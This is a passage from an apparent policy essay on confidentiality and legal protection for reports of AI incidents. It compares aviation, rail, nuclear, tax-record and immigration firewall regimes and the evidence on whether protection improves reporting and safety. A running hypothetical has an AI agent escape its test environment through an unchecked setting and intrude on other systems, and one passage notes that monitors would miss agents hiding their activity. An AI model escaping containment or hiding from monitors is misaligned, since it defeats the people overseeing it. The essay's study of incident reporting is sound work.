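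CIRCIA gives voluntary reports the same protections, which could help a developer whose agent attacked someone else. It is unclear whether those protections apply before the rule takes effect, and no court appears to have considered whether they cover a company's report of an intrusion by its own system.

Companies can use the 2015 act now, for as long as Congress keeps renewing it. It covers threats and vulnerabilities even when there is no human attacker, and its definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in a process or procedure. The engineer's company could plausibly share that one unchecked setting was enough to let an agent out. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training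 another model on its answers.

A third American law, passed in 2002, covers information about critical infrastructure. A company that voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of vital systems can ask for it to be protected from public release and from direct use in civil suits. But officials may still use it "in furtherance of an investigation or the prosecution of a criminal act", according to the U.S. Code. A developer might qualify for this protection for a report that its agent had threatened a power company, for example, but not for most failed tests.

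The health laws cover AI only when it is used in patient care. A hospital could send a patient safety organisation an account of an AI tool that misread a scan, and the account would be privileged like any other. The company that built the tool is not a "provider" under the 2005 act. The U.S. Code lets the health department add other kinds of provider by regulation. These might one day include makers of medical AI, but could hardly include a laboratory testing a hacking agent.

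The offshore model might need the least new law. An American statistics agency could in principle agree to collect AI incident reports under the same confidentiality act, and its staff would then risk prison for passing them to an enforcement agency. Publishing the lessons would be difficult, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If a bulletin described how one of them had lost control of an agent through an unchecked network setting, rivals or the press might be able to guess the company.

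## Can a firewall or a memorandum between agencies hold?

A memorandum between agencies holds only as long as the agencies want it to. A statute is stronger because people can ask a judge to enforce it, but officials may break it before the judge rules, and legislators can change it. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement the addresses of about 47,000 people, despite a federal law meant to keep tax records confidential. The most reliable way to protect an AI incident report is to keep sensitive details out of government files, because an agency can't hand over details it never collected.

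### What a memorandum binds

Senior officials of each agency usually sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU). It sets out the legal powers the agencies are relying on, what each will share or withhold, and how staff must store what they receive. Many MOUs let either agency withdraw by giving written notice, and some set a date for review. The people whose information is covered do not sign, and the agencies do not have to ask them before changing the terms.

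A memorandum between agencies cannot change the law, so an agency must still disclose a document if a statute requires it. The memorandum also does not bind a grand jury, a judge in a civil case or a committee of Congress. An agency that receives a subpoena may argue that disclosure would damage its reporting scheme, as the airline Comair argued about its pilots' reports, but a judge may order disclosure anyway.

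Suppose the engineer sends her account to a safety agency that has promised, in a memorandum of understanding with ICE, not to share such accounts. If the agency shared hers anyway, she would probably lose a lawsuit over the broken promise, because officials often disclaim any duty to outsiders in these agreements. For example, IRS and ICE's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on tax records "does not confer any rights or benefits on any third party".

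She would also have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, which lets judges review only "final" decisions with legal consequences. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the document the IRS and ICE had signed was a "nonbinding policy statement without legal effect" that judges could not review (Edwards, 2026).

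A regulation is firmer than a memorandum because courts can hold an agency to its own regulations until it amends them, which usually requires public consultation. The FAA's ban on using pilots' reports for enforcement is a regulation, whereas its agreement with NASA is only a memorandum.

### Britain's cyber security centre and its data regulator

A British company that suffers a cyberattack can ask the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for help. Some hesitate because they fear the centre will tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which can fine them for poor security. In September 2023 the heads of both bodies signed a memorandum of understanding to remove that fear. Inside Privacy's *ICO Encourages Organizations to Cooperate with NCSC and Flags Potential Reduction* quotes a clause saying that the NCSC will not give the ICO what a company has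 told it about an incident unless the company consents. The NCSC also will not offer an opinion on whether the company has a legal duty to notify the regulator, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MoU setting out how they will*.

ICO and NCSC (2023) describe their MOU as a "statement of intent" that creates no legally binding obligations, and the law firm Wiggin adds that they will review it every two years. The NCSC's promise not to share such information is stronger than this sounds. The Record reports that the NCSC, part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, believes sharing it would be illegal under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. That law would still apply if either body abandoned the MOU.

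In 2024 the National Crime Agency (NCA) made the same promise in a near-identical MOU with the ICO, according to Slaughter and May (2024). But the ICO and NCA cite a statute that allows the NCA to share data with the ICO, so the NCA is choosing not to use a power it has. It could withdraw its promise more easily than the NCSC could.

Both promises are made to the company, so an AI developer in London that asked the NCSC for help after an agent escaped could consent to disclosure without asking the engineer who had skipped the check. The NCSC's promise also covers only disclosure to the ICO, and the 1994 Act allows GCHQ to disclose information for criminal proceedings.

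### The nuclear industry's private reviewers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams review plants and circulate lessons from equipment failures and mistakes. The industry's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wants to learn from this work without frightening operators into telling INPO less.

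NRC and INPO have managed this for decades through a series of agreements. In the 2010 version, they agreed on how NRC would control INPO's proprietary documents, and INPO promised to supply an affidavit justifying their secrecy. Little had changed since the previous version in 2005. Andersen (2010), in *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*, attributed the revision to a new name for one of INPO's products.

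Secrecy under these agreements has always been conditional. Under an earlier one, as the NRC (2024) describes it, the regulator would protect INPO's information only "insofar as law permits". The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, used the Freedom of Information Act to request INPO's reports on safety events. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them under the act's exemption for confidential commercial information, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Without that exemption, the agreement could not have protected the reports.

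INPO can also show the regulator a document without giving it a copy. Law Insider's *INPO Activities Sample Clauses* reproduces a clause that lets NRC staff read INPO's evaluations of plant construction at the site or at INPO's Atlanta offices. Public-records requests generally cover only documents that an agency holds, so they don't cover these evaluations. An AI developer could likewise let a government institute read an internal review on its premises, but a prosecutor could still subpoena the review from the developer.

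The NRC can leave much of INPO's material alone because it has its own inspectors at the plants, and operators must report serious events to it directly. Even so, campaigners in Syracuse, New York, objected that INPO's evaluations took the place of the NRC's own, and argued that the public should see them.

### A railway agreement that unions sign

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, in which NASA collects reports of near misses from American railway workers, makes a more direct promise to individual employees. According to NASA, workers who report qualifying events receive waivers of both company discipline and enforcement by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, under agreements between the FRA, the railways and the unions. The union can object if a railway or the FRA tries to withdraw its waiver.

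Who a memorandum protects depends on who signs it. In February 2024, the Norfolk Southern railway and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) signed one with the unions for train crews, yardmasters and locomotive engineers (FRA, *Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024). The dispatchers' union signed a separate agreement in August (FRA, *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024). Between those dates, a locomotive engineer and a dispatcher involved in the same near miss could have had different protection.

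The Federal Railroad Administration's *Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2019) for a Chicago railway puts conditions on protection. One article covers when a reporting employee loses it, and another covers the deadline for filing.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) could not make all of these promises by agreement alone. Its own regulations require railways to revoke a locomotive engineer's certification to drive trains after certain violations, so it had to issue formal waivers to the participating railways. In 2026 the FRA wrote those "longstanding waivers" into its regulations, citing among other reasons the president's order to reduce regulation. It would now need another rulemaking to remove that part of the protection.

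The parties to an AI scheme that copied this three-way form should agree in advance whether someone who has already reported keeps her protection if the scheme ends. Otherwise, her employer could wait for the agreement to expire and then discipline her.

### Firewalls against immigration enforcement

All three schemes keep reports away from a safety or data regulator, but a foreign engineer also needs protection from immigration officials, who have no part in them. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a body of the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), described what this would require in its General Policy Recommendation No. 16 of 2016. The recommendation uses "firewall" to mean a strict separation between immigration enforcement and services such as schools, hospitals, labour inspection and the courts. It calls on governments to clearly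 prohibit these services from sharing the personal data of migrants suspected of being in the country illegally for immigration control, and not to oblige the services to report such migrants. It says the prohibition should also bind private bodies.

The commission wanted people to be able to see a doctor or report an abusive employer without risking deportation. The engineer has a valid visa, so she falls outside its definition until she loses her job and overstays. The same reasoning still applies to her, because she must also decide whether to give an authority information that could end her right to stay. A memorandum of understanding would not meet the commission's standard because it does not clearly prohibit anything. The commission's recommendation does not bind governments either.

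The United States tried a weaker version in 2011 with a memorandum between the Department of Labor and the Department of Homeland Security. Labour inspectors depend on workers to report unpaid wages and unsafe conditions, and some employers had learned they could silence a complaint by calling ICE. ICE agreed to generally stay away from a workplace while labour officials were investigating a dispute there, and to be alert to tips from employers trying to misuse immigration enforcement.

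The 2011 agreement restrained civil enforcement at the workplace. In August 2019 ICE arrested about 680 workers at poultry plants in Mississippi. One plant belonged to Koch Foods, which had paid $3.75 million a year earlier to settle a federal suit over the harassment of its workers. Some advocates suspected that the raid was connected to the settlement, but nobody has proved it. ICE used criminal search warrants, so the agreement would not have prevented the raids.

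The agreement also had exceptions for national security, critical infrastructure and federal crimes other than illegal employment. These may be tolerable in a restaurant overtime dispute, but at an AI developer they could cover almost everything, because officials already treat the most advanced models as a matter of national security. A break-in by an AI agent also looks like a federal crime until someone has investigated it.

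### Tax records and immigration enforcement

People without legal status owe American income tax, and many pay it using a number that the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. For years they had some reason to think this was safe. According to Edwards, the IRS's manual treated requests for "addresses only" as invalid, and in 2017 the agency told a newspaper that it was not authorised to share tax data with ICE.

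The law behind that assurance is section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress passed in 1976 after the Nixon White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list". It makes tax information confidential unless an exception applies. The exception that the IRS used in 2025, section 6103(i)(2), covers investigations of non-tax crimes and doesn't require a judge to approve the request. It excludes most of what taxpayers themselves supply, but it lets the IRS disclose their names and addresses.

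The head of the agency, or another official listed in the law, must first request the information in writing. The request must include the person's name and address, the tax years, the criminal statute at issue and the reason the information is relevant. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in that investigation or case may receive the information, and only for that purpose.

Deportation is a civil matter, so ICE had to cite a crime to get addresses from the IRS. It relied mainly on a law that punishes people who wilfully stay after a final order to leave. In the April 2025 memorandum, Homeland Security stated that everyone whose address it sought was under criminal investigation. The exchange began after officials signed a second document, IRS and ICE's *Implementing Agreement for the Memorandum of Understanding for the Exchange of Information* (2025).

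ICE then requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS found 42,695 of them by matching names and taxpayer numbers, without comparing the address ICE had supplied with its own records. Its system checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could be a postal code. Some entries in that field read "Unknown Address". A single ICE employee received all the results.

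Several organisations sued, and the courts have reached different results on the agreement and on what the IRS did under it. In February 2026 Edwards, writing for three judges, refused to block the agreement. He found the exception's text "crystal clear" in allowing the IRS to disclose an address alone. He gave little weight to the agency's old manual, which lacked the force of law. He also agreed with the trial judge that the IRS must answer a valid request "regardless of what happens to the MOU", so cancelling the agreement would not restore the old protection.

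In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the IRS's sharing of taxpayer data with ICE. She later wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. The appeals court in Washington upheld her order on 8 September 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it could review the data sharing because the IRS had departed from its own agreement.

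The appeals judges found that the IRS had likely violated the statute by not requiring ICE to supply an address for each person and by not limiting the results to staff working on each case. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) quotes their statement that the government had no legitimate interest in "conducting criminal investigations in violation of the statute". The judges also warned that officials could face civil and criminal penalties for wilful disclosures.

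In February 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE and Homeland Security not to look at or use the addresses that ICE already had. The government has appealed, arguing that the exchange is lawful and that the organisations have no right to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). At the hearing on 7 October, judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The appeals court did not appear to have ruled by late November, and none of the three cases has reached a final judgment.

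The statute has stopped the exchange, at least for now, which the agreement failed to do. But the first order came months after ICE had received the addresses, and a court cannot undo what officers have already learned. The protection also depended partly on an interpretation that the IRS abandoned without any change in the law. The remaining protection is mostly procedural. Under Edwards's reading, the IRS would have to reply if ICE assigned an investigator to each name and sent a proper address and reason.

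Many reporting laws, including the American and Australian cyber laws, similarly allow officials to use reports in criminal investigations. Officials who want information for a civil purpose, such as deporting someone, could first cite a crime to obtain it. Drafters could guard against this by barring any later use of the information in an immigration case, whatever the original reason for disclosing it.

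### The assurances given to DACA applicants

In 2012 the government invited people who had come to the country illegally as children to apply for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a temporary reprieve from deportation. Applicants had to give their addresses and fingerprints and show that they had no legal status. Like the engineer, they had to give the authorities the evidence that could harm them most.

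Homeland Security assured applicants for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) that it would not pass their information to ICE for deportation, except in cases such as fraud or serious crime. In the same instructions, it reserved the right to change the policy "at any time without notice" and said that nobody could enforce it. Roughly 800,000 people had received DACA by September 2017, when the Trump administration announced the end of the programme. The department then said it would not "proactively" provide the information to ICE, which left room for answering requests.

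In 2018 a federal judge in Maryland allowed the programme to end but ordered the government to keep its assurance. He applied estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from breaking a promise others have relied on. An appeals court set that order aside in 2019, in part because the government had warned from the start that the policy could change. The Supreme Court kept the programme in place in 2020 on other grounds, and in 2022 Homeland Security wrote limits on the use of applicants' information into a regulation.

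The engineer would have equally little basis to sue under an AI scheme with a similar disclaimer. Agency lawyers routinely add such wording, so it could easily appear at the end of an incident form that promises confidentiality on its first page.

### When Congress opens the files

When Americans answered the 1940 census, the law required the Census Bureau to keep their answers confidential. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress suspended that protection in the Second War Powers Act, which let any federal agency obtain census information for use in the war.

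The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson have documented that in 1943 the Treasury asked the Census Bureau for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Within about a week, the bureau gave a list of 79 people to the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury. For decades afterward, the bureau maintained that it had released no information about individuals. Congress restored the confidentiality of census data in 1947.

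The Census Bureau's lawful statistics did much more harm than its list of names. The bureau had already counted Japanese Americans by small area, and the army used those counts, which contained no names, to plan the forced removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast. An AI agency would give immigration and export-control officials similar help if it published how many foreign nationals at each developer could open a model's files.

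Congress did something comparable, on a smaller scale, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the Patriot Act allowed the attorney general to seek a court order for confidential data from federal education surveys in terrorism cases. Congress could amend the offshore oil scheme's strict secrecy in the same way, along with that of any AI scheme built on the same statistics law. A catastrophe caused by an AI system would be a likely occasion for such an amendment. A statute is still harder to undo than an MOU, because Congress has to vote in public, while two cabinet secretaries can sign a new agreement in a day.

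### An AI incident report in a state office

A firewall is easier to maintain at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, because the office is outside the federal government. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on people buying handguns. By the same principle, a federal agency cannot simply order state officials to search their incident files for it. California could also forbid the office from volunteering information to immigration authorities, but SB 53 currently allows officials to share reports with the federal government.

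One federal statute complicates such a ban because it bars states from forbidding their officials to tell immigration authorities about a person's citizenship or immigration status. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California read the statute narrowly, to exclude details such as home addresses, and some trial judges have held it unconstitutional. But if an incident form recorded that the engineer was on a work visa, that would be the hardest part of the report for the state to protect, and the state does not need to ask for it.

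California would have less room to refuse a subpoena. Oregon law required police to get a court order to see records in the state's prescription database. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration sent subpoenas that no judge had approved, and in 2017 the same appeals court ruled that federal drug law overrode Oregon's requirement. ICE can also issue subpoenas without a judge's approval, but if a state ignores one, ICE has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The state can then object that the demand is too broad or has no proper purpose.

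A federal grand jury has wider powers, and a state's promise of secrecy would rarely stop it. In a federal criminal case, federal law decides which privileges apply, so prosecutors might obtain a report that California had made privileged. The privilege would offer more protection against private parties. California's judges would have to respect it if the company whose records the agent copied sued under state law.

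The office can best protect the engineer by holding less information about her. A developer can already comply with SB 53 without naming anyone. If officials needed to speak to her, they could follow NASA's practice with pilots and return or destroy her contact details afterward. They would have to do this on a fixed schedule, adopted in advance and consistent with state record-retention rules, because destroying a file to obstruct an investigation is a crime.

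The drawback is that officials could not go back to her with new questions months later, after a similar escape elsewhere. An empty state file also would not stop a determined investigator, because a federal agent could subpoena her employer, which still has the server logs and the account she wrote the morning after the break-in.

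## Does protection bring in more reports and make systems safer?

Protection usually seems to bring in more reports, but there is much less evidence that it reduces harm. The best result comes from one American railway site, where derailments blamed on human error fell by 41% but changed little at a comparison site on the same railway. At another site, these derailments also fell by 41%, but they fell almost as much where the scheme did not operate. None of the studies below included an AI developer.

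### What a rise in reports can mean

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose agents at an AI developer escape from their test environments 100 times in a year and staff report 10 of the escapes. The company then promises not to punish anyone who reports, and the next year it receives 30 reports. Staff may have become three times as likely to report an escape, or they may still be reporting one in ten, with escapes up to 300 because the company is running more tests on more capable agents. To tell which, the company would need a separate count of escapes, for example from network logs.

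Some people also report mainly to protect themselves. A worker who expects her manager to find out about a mistake may file a brief report because the rules spare her a penalty if she does. The FAA's head suspected pilots of this in 1979.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Reports to the American railways' close-call scheme fell by 64% from 2019 to 2020 (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*). The scheme's promises had not changed, but the pandemic had cut the number of trains and sent many experienced staff home or into retirement.

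### When aviation law changed

Supporters of legal protection often cite three changes in aviation. The earliest was the FAA's promise, in force from 1968 to 1971, not to punish pilots who reported near mid-air collisions. The agency's study for 1968 counted more than 2,000 reports, and the usual account is that the number dropped after the promise lapsed. But the FAA was also publicising a special study and asking pilots to take part, so the promise was only one reason to report. Pilots later came to distrust that study, which gave them another reason to stop reporting.

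In 2001, Denmark's parliament required air traffic controllers and pilots to report safety events, and in return protected them from punishment and kept their reports confidential. Reports at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, rose from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in the year after, according to one of its managers, Peter Majgård Nørbjerg.

That comparison probably exaggerates the change. By the same account, reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so the earlier total seems to have covered only this kind of event. If so, the like-for-like increase was about threefold. The law also introduced a duty to report at the same time as the protection, and the totals do not show which of them led controllers to file more reports. Nor do they show whether flying in Denmark became safer.

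A Dutch case suggests that prosecution can reduce reporting. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors later charged three controllers. Controllers reportedly filed about half as many incident reports afterwards. That figure spread through the writing of Bert Ruitenberg, a controller active in the profession's international federation, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. Ruitenberg's profession had an interest in showing that the prosecution did damage. Without yearly totals, it is also unclear whether reporting had been unusually high before the case or how quickly it recovered.

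The number of reports moved in the expected direction after all three changes, and the Dutch case suggests that a single prosecution can undo years of persuading people to report. But these are before-and-after counts without a comparison group, and none measures harm.

### Four railway pilots

The railway evidence is better because evaluators counted derailments as well as reports. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed pilots of the close-call scheme at two freight and two passenger railways. They collected data over five years at each site, interviewed staff and surveyed them about safety culture. At each site, a team from management, unions and the regulator studied the reports without seeing workers' names and proposed remedies.

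| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before | After | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-error derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | Down 41% | Another site at the same railway: up 9%, not statistically significant |
| 2 | Derailments from previously damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | Down 30% | The same site in months of little or no reporting |
| 3 | Yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | Down 20%, not statistically significant | None |
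| 4 | All derailments per year | 22 | 15 | Down 32% | Areas outside the scheme: down 40% |

Site 1 gives the strongest evidence that a protected scheme can reduce harm. Its team responded to reports by adding a camera to the yard and making switch positions easier to see. The comparison site had a similar workforce and traffic volume and answered to the same senior manager, but it began with fewer than half as many derailments per car moved. Site 1 therefore had more room to improve, and sites with unusually bad records often get better without any help. Site 1 was also running another safety programme for part of the period.

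Human-error derailments fell by 41% at Site 4, the same drop as at Site 1, but they also fell by 39% in the areas outside the scheme. Ranney and colleagues concluded that the scheme had made no difference. Without the figures from outside the scheme, the railway could have claimed the same success as at Site 1.

At Site 2, the evaluators found a plausible way for protection itself to prevent accidents. A train that runs through a switch set the wrong way damages it. Crews used to attempt the repair themselves rather than risk discipline, and a bad repair could derail a later train. Under the scheme, they could tell a supervisor at once, and qualified staff fixed the switch. This could prevent derailments without anyone analysing the report. Similarly, an engineer who fears punishment may quietly correct a network setting and leave colleagues to repeat the mistake in the next environment.

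The figures for Site 2 are less convincing than the explanation. The evaluators found an effect only when they compared months in which crews had reported a damaged switch with months without such a report, including almost four years before the scheme began. They chose this comparison after staff had told them how the scheme prevented derailments. A similar comparison showed an 18% fall in injuries, with the evaluators and the site's own team deciding which remedies could have affected injuries. Evaluators who know the results can easily favour a comparison that shows a benefit, even without meaning to.

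### More reports with less safety, and the reverse

Site 4, the one with no safety benefit, received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Many gave little detail. Ranney and colleagues attribute this to workers who used the scheme to avoid punishment and distrusted management's motives. Management had introduced a harsher disciplinary system at the same time, and one worker who filed a report lost six months of work over a related offence. The share of staff willing to report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while at Sites 1 and 2 it rose from about half to 83%.

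Recorded damage is also a misleading measure of safety. At Site 1, managers went from logging an average of 0.3 incidents a month in a category made up mainly of damaged switches to logging 2.8 later in the scheme. Over the same period, the cost of human-error incidents per car moved fell by about half, although the evaluators could not rule out chance and had excluded one month with a derailment that cost over $2 million. From the log alone, the yard would have seemed to be getting more dangerous. Some people at Site 2 drew that conclusion about their own yard, and the team had to explain that crews were now admitting damage they had previously hidden.

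An AI regulator could also mistake more reports for worse safety. If a developer that starts protecting its staff reports 80 escapes by its agents and a rival reports five, the first company may know more about what its agents do. Publishing a ranking of companies by number of incidents would then penalise the one that had persuaded its staff to report them.

Falls in disciplinary hearings are also weak evidence of safer work, because they result partly from the scheme sparing people who report. Site 3 held 39% fewer hearings after the scheme began, and staff at Site 1 estimated a fall of about 90%. Ranney and colleagues refused to count withdrawn driving certificates as a measure of speeding for the same reason, even though speeding was the most common subject of reports and they found no other reliable way to tell whether it had declined. The fall in hearings did save money, since Site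 3 avoided an estimated 89 of them at about $10,000 each.

The evaluation had weaknesses that different measures would not fix. The four railways volunteered, and managers chose which on-duty staff were interviewed. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) paid for the study, employed one of its authors and used its results to recruit more railways. The evaluators also told each site what was working, which the sites could not have learned on their own, so a railway without this help might do worse.

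Site 1 left the scheme even though it had improved the most, partly because it doubted that a national database would keep the site and its workers anonymous. Site 4 also left. By 2019 all eight participating railways carried passengers, and the large freight companies were not taking part.

### What happened when the scheme grew

As more railways joined, the evidence that the scheme prevented accidents weakened. For their 2024 evaluation, Multer and colleagues used an FRA analysis of accidents per million train miles. Participating railways did better than the others in some cases, but not consistently from year to year. The analysis could not separate the scheme's effect from the effects of other safety measures, and railways that choose to join may differ from those that do not.

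Of the railways the evaluators studied, only New York's Metro-North formally tracked what it had changed in response to reports and whether safety improved, so most could not have said whether protecting reports made them safer. Of the 232 remedies that railways had recorded, the evaluators classed 43.5% as administrative or organisational and only 15.5% as engineering changes. A memo reminding crews of a rule is easy to issue, but it probably prevents fewer accidents than redesigning the equipment. A protected report can therefore make people safer only if the railway acts on it and chooses an effective remedy.

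Trust takes longer to build than a short trial allows. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers the first nine months of a trial at three terminals of a large freight railway. Staff doubted that the scheme would keep their names confidential or protect them from discipline, and many of their reports lacked the detail that the review teams needed. Members of those teams suspected that the planned length of 12 months made these problems worse, because the railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. The evaluators did not measure accidents. An AI company that tried a protected channel for a year and received few reports could easily conclude too soon that its engineers had nothing to report.

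### Immigration enforcement and workplace complaints

Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, examined the effects of workers becoming more afraid, whereas the railway studies examined the effects of workers gaining protection. They studied Secure Communities, an American programme that checked the fingerprints of people booked into local jails against immigration records. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013. Grittner and Johnson found that after a county joined, workplaces with Hispanic workers sent substantially fewer complaints to government safety regulators and had more injuries.

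This could be studied because counties joined the programme at different times. Suppose one county joined in 2009 and a similar one in 2011, so that in 2010 only workers in the first county faced the programme. If complaints fell more there than in the second county, and mainly at workplaces with Hispanic workers, the programme is the likely reason, because national events such as a new safety rule would have affected both counties. The Upjohn Institute's *Workers' Willingness to Exercise Their Right to Complain to OSHA*, which describes the research plan, proposed this kind of comparison for both complaints and injuries.

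The method assumes that the two counties would have followed similar paths without the programme, which nobody can check fully. Counties joined during and after a deep recession, and the collapse in building work hit some places much harder than others. Comparing with other workplaces in the same county removes part of this problem, but not all of it if Hispanic workers had jobs in the industries that suffered most.

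This is the most useful study for separating candour from safety, because complaints fell while injuries rose. Safer workplaces therefore do not explain the fall in complaints. Grittner and Johnson think injuries most likely rose because employers put less effort into safety once they realised that workers were less willing to complain. If they are right, fear of the authorities helped to create hazards as well as hide them.

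In an earlier draft, Grittner and Johnson (2020) found that more dangerous workplaces generally produced more complaints, but that the pattern reversed where a larger share of workers were Hispanic. Inspectors who relied on complaints would have tended to miss dangerous sites among those workplaces. An AI regulator that sent inspectors wherever staff reported the most incidents could likewise overlook a developer whose foreign engineers were too worried to report.

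The comparison with AI engineers is imperfect. Many of the workers frightened by Secure Communities had no legal status or lived with someone who had none, while the engineer holds a valid visa. They were also complaining about their employers' failures, whereas she would be admitting her own. Fear also depends on what people expect, which is hard to measure. Paula Flores, who was pruning grapevines near Bakersfield after a Border Patrol operation, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that if supervisors threatened workers with immigration, "obviously, nobody would report anything". She had no complaint about her own job and was describing a hypothetical threat.

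The study also does not show that a promise would reverse the damage. According to a summary, *Deterring Worker Complaints Worsens Workplace Safety* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) recommends formal guarantees that a complaint will not lead to an investigation of the worker's immigration status. But it studied the arrival of enforcement, not the effect of such guarantees. Workers who have learned to fear an authority may not believe its guarantee, as the freight railway's staff doubted the one they were given.

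### Laboratory workers and the "30-day club"

Interviews can show why people stay silent, but not how often. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents and five who worked in aviation. Two of the 15 laboratory workers said their managers encouraged reports, one had no reporting system, and the other 12 said people reported only serious incidents. One described a colleague who had not worn goggles while fetching HIV samples. A vial burst and drops reached the colleague's eyes, but the colleague told the supervisor only after a lot of persuasion.

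The aviation workers described a culture in which the law protected them and staying silent was itself a violation. One controller with over 30 years' experience remembered an earlier time, when air traffic services had to keep radar and voice tapes for 30 days. Controllers who had made a serious mistake said nothing until the tapes had been reused, then talked about it freely. They called this joining the "30-day club".

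The same thing could happen at an AI developer that deletes its test logs on a fixed schedule. An engineer might wait for the logs to expire before telling colleagues what went wrong, and by then other teams could have repeated the mistake. Keeping the logs for a long time would remove the reason to wait, if staff trusted the company not to search them for someone to blame.

The interviews cannot show that legal protection caused the difference between the two groups. Vijayan recruited people from her own network. She asked laboratory workers whether they feared reporting, but asked aviation workers how organisations could address that fear, which encouraged the answers each group gave. The two industries also differ in training, staffing and how many people one mistake could kill. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Vijayan predicts that laboratory workers will start reporting if managers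 promise not to assign blame, but her interviews did not test this.

The reasons people gave are still useful because several have nothing to do with the law. Laboratory workers mentioned complicated paperwork, looking clumsy and the new rules that followed each report. At the railways' Site 4, 55% of the workers who were unwilling to report called the process too much of a bother, while 29% worried about punishment. Even with complete immunity, an engineer might not report an incident if the form is too long.

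### A test for AI developers

A developer could test a protected channel by introducing it to some teams before others, in random order. The early teams would have written protection from discipline and an outside recipient for their reports, while the others would keep the existing system until their turn. If managers chose the order, they would be tempted to start with the most careful teams.

The company would have to record incidents independently for several months before the first team joined. Network monitors could count each time an agent reached a system outside its test environment, whether or not anyone reported it. Evaluators could then measure three things:

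- **Candour:** the share of logged escapes that staff reported.
- **Usefulness:** whether a report explained something that the logs did not, such as the engineer's skipped check. Reviewers should judge this without knowing which teams had protection.
- **Safety:** the number of escapes per thousand test runs, and how often the same cause led to another one.

If protection worked, the share of incidents that staff report would rise first and escapes would fall later. If the number of reports rose but the share did not, that would mean only that more was going wrong. If the share rose but the reports contained nothing new, staff would probably be filing to get protection, as they seem to have done at Site 4.

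Such a trial would have its own problems. Engineers change teams and talk to one another, so lessons from protected teams would reach the rest and make the benefit look smaller. The monitors would miss some escapes, most likely those by agents that hid their activity. Staff might report more simply because they knew evaluators were comparing them. Evaluators would also need results from several developers, since managers at some companies might keep their promises better than managers at others.

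A company can promise not to discipline its engineers, but it cannot randomly assign protection from prosecutors or visa officers. To study those risks, researchers would need a legal change that reached some places or groups before others, as Secure Communities did. If Congress barred immigration officials from using incident reports, researchers could compare visa holders with citizens before and after the change. They would need to use anonymous surveys, because a file recording which reporters held visas could expose them to the immigration enforcement the law was meant to prevent.

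Researchers could start sooner with an experiment that needs no change in the law. They could describe the engineer's mistake to staff at several developers and ask whether they would report it. Half would read a version in which the law barred the use of the report in immigration or criminal enforcement, and half a version without that protection. Comparing visa holders' answers across the two groups would give a first estimate of how much the legal risk matters to them, although people do not always do what they say they would in a survey.

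Neither approach would soon show whether protection prevents the worst events. Thefts of a leading model's weights are too rare for a trial at a few companies to detect a change. Evaluators would have to track smaller failures and assume that the same weaknesses lead to the larger ones. The railway evaluators made a similar assumption about close calls, and even there they found a convincing fall in accidents, relative to a comparison site, at only one of four sites.

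## How far should protection go, and should companies have it at all?

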